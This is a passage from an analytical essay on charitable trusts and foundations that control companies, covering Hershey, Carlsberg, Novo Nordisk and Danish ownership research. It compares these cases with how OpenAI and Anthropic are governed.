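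The trustees did have a surplus, but they could have used it in other ways. The deed restricted admission to white boys without fathers, and the school later admitted children of other races, girls, and children whose parents were alive but poor. Those changes also required departing from the deed, but they kept the money for poor children. A medical center serves far more people but is further from what the Hersheys asked for. Under the standard the judge applied to Marin County's money in the Buck case, the trustees should have lost.

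In July 2002 the Hershey Trust announced that it might sell control of the chocolate company. The trust held 77% of the votes and about 31% of the stock, and more than half of its wealth was in this one company. The attorney general's office had itself raised the lack of diversification with the trustees. But the town feared for its factories, and workers, retired executives and former students campaigned against a sale. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked the court to stop it, and the judge did so on September 4. Wrigley offered $12.5 billion, or $89 a share, for the company, whose stock had traded at $62.50 before the announcement. On September 17 the trustees voted 10 to 7 to drop the sale, and an appeals court upheld the judge's order the next day.

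Under the wording of the deed, the trustees had the better claim to be serving the trust's purpose, because the beneficiaries were children, not the town or the factory workers. At Wrigley's price, the trust's shares were worth about $3.9 billion, more than $1 billion above their value before the announcement. A trust that relies on one company can also lose most of its money if that company fails.

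The objectors replied that Hershey had built the town, the company and the school to support each other, and that his life was the best guide to what he wanted. The evidence for this is good, since he put the school next to the factory and paid for parks, housing and a theater. But he wrote a deed for a school, and he could have included protection for the factory if he had wanted it. The better argument against the sale is that the children might have gained little from it. The school had roughly 1,200 pupils and an endowment of more than $5 billion, so the trustees' willingness to spend was what limited its work. The trust's assets reached $17.4 billion by 2021 without a sale, although a diversified portfolio would also have grown a great deal.

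On balance, the trustees were slightly truer to the purpose in 2002 than in 1963. Yet the state's attorneys general accepted the departure in 1963 and blocked the more faithful decision in 2002. Both times they seem to have asked what was good for Pennsylvania, the same mistake that Roger Traynor identified in the osteopathic college case.

The legislature then adopted a law in November 2002 that requires trustees in the Hershey Trust's position to consider the effect on the community and get a court's approval before giving up control. The law did not change the deed, which still names only children.

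Outsiders who wanted to defend the children had less success. In 2006 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the school's alumni association lacked standing to challenge changes in how the trust was run. LeRoy Zimmerman, the state's attorney general in the 1980s, later chaired the Hershey Trust Company and resigned at the end of 2011. In 2013 the attorney general's office ended a two-year investigation of the company with no finding of wrongdoing, but required reforms. An attorney general's office may struggle to appear independent, even when it acts properly, if its former head can go on to lead a charity it supervises.

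### Foundations that own companies

In northern Europe, foundations have controlled large companies for generations. An industrial or enterprise foundation is a nonprofit without owners or members that holds a controlling stake in a business, usually because the founder gave it one. Such foundations are rare in the United States, partly because tax law heavily penalizes most private foundations that keep control of a company.

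The brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science, and it received his brewery after he died in 1887. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the foundation's directors from among its own members. By contrast, no outside body elected OpenAI's board in 2023.

The Carlsberg Foundation's charter once required it to own more than half of the brewery's stock. In 2007 the foundation got permission to own less as long as it kept a majority of the votes, and the following year Carlsberg sold new shares to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. A foundation that can't supply the capital its company needs to grow has to give up something, and the Carlsberg Foundation gave up some income but kept control.

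Foundation ownership at Novo Nordisk, which makes Ozempic and Wegovy, dates to the 1920s. According to Copenhagen Business School (2023), two rival Danish insulin companies each came under a foundation, one company listed its shares in 1974, and the foundations merged in 1989. Novo Holdings, the foundation's investment company, holds 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes, because most of its shares carry ten times the votes of the shares the public can buy.

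The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association* list its first purpose as providing "a stable basis for the commercial and research activities" of Novo Nordisk and its sister company Novonesis, followed by medical research, hospital work on diabetes, and other scientific, humanitarian and social causes. The board must prevent any sale of the shares with extra votes. It may give up control only if it thinks this is necessary to keep the business competitive, for example in a merger, and then only with a two-thirds vote and the consent of the Danish authority that oversees foundations. Changing the purposes requires a unanimous vote, in addition to whatever Danish law requires. The investors have no part in these decisions.

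The Novo Nordisk Foundation's directors elect their own successors for one-year terms by a two-thirds vote, as Anthropic's trustees do. According to the foundation's *Board Competency Profile*, the Danish Business Authority checks whether the directors follow the law and the foundation's articles. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation, which owns an ordinary company, therefore has a permanent public supervisor.

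### Replacing Novo Nordisk's board

In 2025 the foundation used its votes to change Novo Nordisk's board. The company had been losing ground to Eli Lilly in the American market for obesity drugs and had already replaced its chief executive with Mike Doustdar. The board offered to add a few directors with new skills and otherwise keep continuity, but the foundation wanted a much larger change. On October 21, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the two sides had not reached "a common understanding" and that seven directors would leave, including the chair, Helge Lund. The board cited the foundation's majority of the votes as one of its reasons for calling a stockholders' meeting.

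The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, as chair of Novo Nordisk for two to three years. He was to help the new managers restore growth and then find a successor. Stockholders elected him and three others on November 14. According to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*, only two of the five stockholder-elected directors then counted as independent. The company nominated more outside directors for its March 2026 meeting. In *Novo Nordisk nomme deux vétérans de l'industrie pharmaceutique*, Jacobsen and Rasmussen treated those nominations as a test of Sørensen's promise to strengthen the board and reported his complaint that the old directors had reacted too slowly in the United States.

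OpenAI's board had to reverse its dismissal of one person in 2023, but the Danish foundation ousted most of a board and kept control. This was partly because Novo Holdings has a separate investment portfolio of 238 billion kroner, about $36 billion, so no investor could threaten the foundation with ruin. The company's chief executive also kept his job, and the foundation publicly supported his plan, so the staff had no dismissed leader to rally around.

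The foundation was also asking the company for faster growth, which investors wanted, so nobody had to give up profit for a purpose. The episode is strong evidence that a foundation can replace directors, but weak evidence that it could make a company stop selling a profitable product.

Kongskov (2026), in *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*, reports that Majken Schultz, who chairs the Carlsberg Foundation, said the dispute had confirmed that her foundation should go in the opposite direction. She wants the foundation to understand the market, have advisers ready for a crisis and make sure the brewery knows its "red lines". Carlsberg has combined the two roles before, when Flemming Besenbacher chaired both its foundation and its brewery for several years from 2012. Schultz may not be neutral, because Henrik Poulsen, one of the seven directors who left Novo Nordisk, became chair of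 Carlsberg's board in 2022.

Her objection still has force, because if Sørensen's plan fails, the foundation will have to judge its own chair, much as OpenAI's shared directors would have to judge themselves. The foundation's defenders can answer that a controlling owner who leaves a slow board in place neglects its first purpose, and that a fixed term limits the danger.

Business results do not yet settle the matter. Business Day's *Novo Nordisk shares slide as investors question growth and pipeline* (2026) reported in September that the shares had fallen more than 70% from their peak and that 13,000 staff had left since the company began cutting costs. Much of the fall came before the new board took office, and drugs take years to develop. But cuts on that scale show that "a stable basis" for the company does not guarantee its employees' jobs.

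### Survival and performance

The case of one company is not enough to show whether foundation ownership works in general. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied the question for three decades, mostly in Denmark, where foundations that own companies are common enough to study statistically.

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compares the survival of 394 Danish companies that belonged to foundations in 2003 with that of about 50,000 other companies through 2012. It estimates that a company owned by a foundation had a 30% chance of lasting more than 40 years, against 10% for the others. These are Kaplan–Meier estimates, which multiply together the share of companies at each age that survived the next year.

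That threefold difference exaggerates the effect of ownership. Founders often give a company to a foundation some 30 years after starting it, so companies that fail young never belong to one. Thomsen and colleagues therefore looked separately at companies that had reached 30. About 70% of those owned by foundations survived to 60, compared with 20% of the rest. But founders may choose foundation ownership for companies that were already sturdy and cautious. The foundation-owned companies also closed or merged less often in the study period than companies in general, but not significantly less often than family firms, so a family that intends to keep the business may do nearly as well as a foundation.

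In the same data, executives left foundation-owned companies less often than other companies, but the difference disappeared after a year of losses. Foundation-owned companies were quicker to lose managers after a bad year than family firms were, perhaps because family firms find it hard to dismiss relatives. Foundation ownership added only about 0.01 to a company's score on a 0-to-1 index of long-term behavior.

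Thomsen and colleagues did not test financial performance. Thomsen's early paper *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996) had found that foundation-owned companies did slightly better than others among Denmark's 300 largest from 1982 to 1992. Schröder and Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2025) studied 296 listed companies from around the world, with 4,466 yearly observations from 2001 to 2020. It matched companies controlled by foundations with others of similar size in the same industry. A foundation counted as controlling if it was the largest owner and held at least 20% of the votes.

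The foundation-owned companies earned a return on assets (yearly operating earnings divided by total assets) about 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher, after adjusting for differences such as size and debt. Investors also valued them more highly per dollar of assets. Economists who expect owners without a personal profit motive to run companies badly would have predicted the opposite.

Schröder and Thomsen do not conclude that foundations are better owners, because founders do not choose at random whether to create one. They answer part of this worry by noting that the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average, longer than any founder could foresee a company's prospects. But if the foundation-owned companies that failed had dropped out before the study began, the remaining ones could look successful even if no founder had predicted it. They also tried to separate cause from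 selection by looking at the 2008 financial crisis, when owners had little time to change, and found that foundation-owned companies recovered their value better.

There are two more reasons for caution about the results. Only 97 of the foundation-owned companies had enough data for the main comparison. The Carlsberg Foundation and several other foundations that own companies also helped pay for the study, and Thomsen acknowledged money from the Novo Nordisk Foundation. This funding does not make the numbers wrong, but independent replication would be very valuable.

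Among the foundation-owned companies in the study, listed ones earned a return on assets about 3.4 percentage points lower than private ones and invested less, which is a warning for a company that has just sold shares to the public. Schröder and Thomsen suggest that outside stockholders press for quick earnings and so weaken the owner's commitment. Listed companies may also differ from private ones in ways that matching on size and industry misses.

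Profit and survival are weak evidence of whether a company serves other people. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025) gives more direct evidence, finding that listed foundation-owned companies scored higher on environmental and social measures than matched companies between 2003 and 2020. These scores mostly reflect policies and disclosures that a rating firm can observe, so they are only a rough guide to whether a foundation restrains its company when doing so is expensive.

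### The cases against the five premises

| Case | Definite purpose | Binding duty | Usable control | Willing enforcer | Terms safe from those they restrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval uses | Yes: a named family's benefit | Yes, once the Chancery acted | Yes | The family | No: the king changed the law |
| Bishop Estate | Fairly: schools | Yes | Yes | Late: the attorney general, two trustees and the IRS | Yes |
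| Hershey Trust | Fairly: a school for poor children | Yes | Yes, until a court blocked the sale | The attorney general, who favored the town | Partly: trustees obtained a court's consent in 1963 |
| Carlsberg | Yes: science and a brewery | Yes | Yes | Danish authorities | Mostly: it relaxed a rule to raise capital |
| Novo Nordisk | Yes: named companies and research | Yes | Yes, as in 2025 | Danish authorities | Yes: investors have no say |
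| OpenAI Foundation | Only in part | Strongest on safety and private gain | No in 2023, untested since | Two attorneys general | Partly: its own board could give up control |
| Anthropic's trust | Only in part | Yes, but with wide discretion | Doubtful without the seventh director | The company and large stockholders | Doubtful: the trust agreement is secret |

The older cases do better in most columns. Where they failed, the holders of control usually had the power to act but used it badly. OpenAI's directors in 2023 were the only holders of control who lacked that power.

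The comparison is weakest on purpose. In the earlier cases, courts could check whether the purpose was being met. A chancellor could ask whether the friends had paid the rents to the family, and a court in Hawaii could count pupils and dollars. The Danish results are informative because keeping the company going is part of the purpose of many of these foundations, so survival is a direct measure of success. Survival doesn't measure success at OpenAI, whose Charter contemplates a situation in which the company should stop competing. A developer could last a century and earn excellent returns after seriously harming the people its purpose was meant to protect.

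AI developers also differ from these historical cases in their need for outside capital. The Bishop Estate drew its income from land, and Hershey's school from chocolate. Thomsen and colleagues concluded that foundation ownership suits companies that can fund much of their growth from their own earnings. Foundations do seem to make borrowing easier. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (2024) summarizes a study of bank loans to 411 listed companies, in which foundation control was associated with better creditworthiness. But banks lend against predictable earnings, and Anthropic's spending commitments far exceed its cash. Under the Novo Nordisk Foundation's articles, the board is to save money so that the foundation can buy new shares and keep control when the company raises capital. Anthropic's trust owns one share that pays nothing, and the OpenAI Foundation's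 wealth is almost entirely OpenAI stock, so neither could replace the money of an investor who withdrew.

The last difference is how far the damage can be repaired. Judges replaced the Bishop Estate's trustees, and the schools went on with most of the fortune intact. The Hershey trust could earn back even the $50 million that left the school in 1963. Medieval law already recognized that some losses could not be undone. Once the land had passed to an innocent buyer, the family could claim only money from the friend who had sold it. An AI developer may reach that point quickly. Once it publishes a model for anyone to download, no court can call back the copies, and money may not compensate people for an accident or an attack.

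Courts have sometimes required advance approval for irreversible decisions, as the Pennsylvania judge did when he stopped the sale of Hershey before anyone had signed. The nearest equivalent at the two AI developers is the OpenAI Foundation safety committee's power to halt a release. Anthropic's trustees can change who sits on the board, but the model may already have been released by the time a new board meets.
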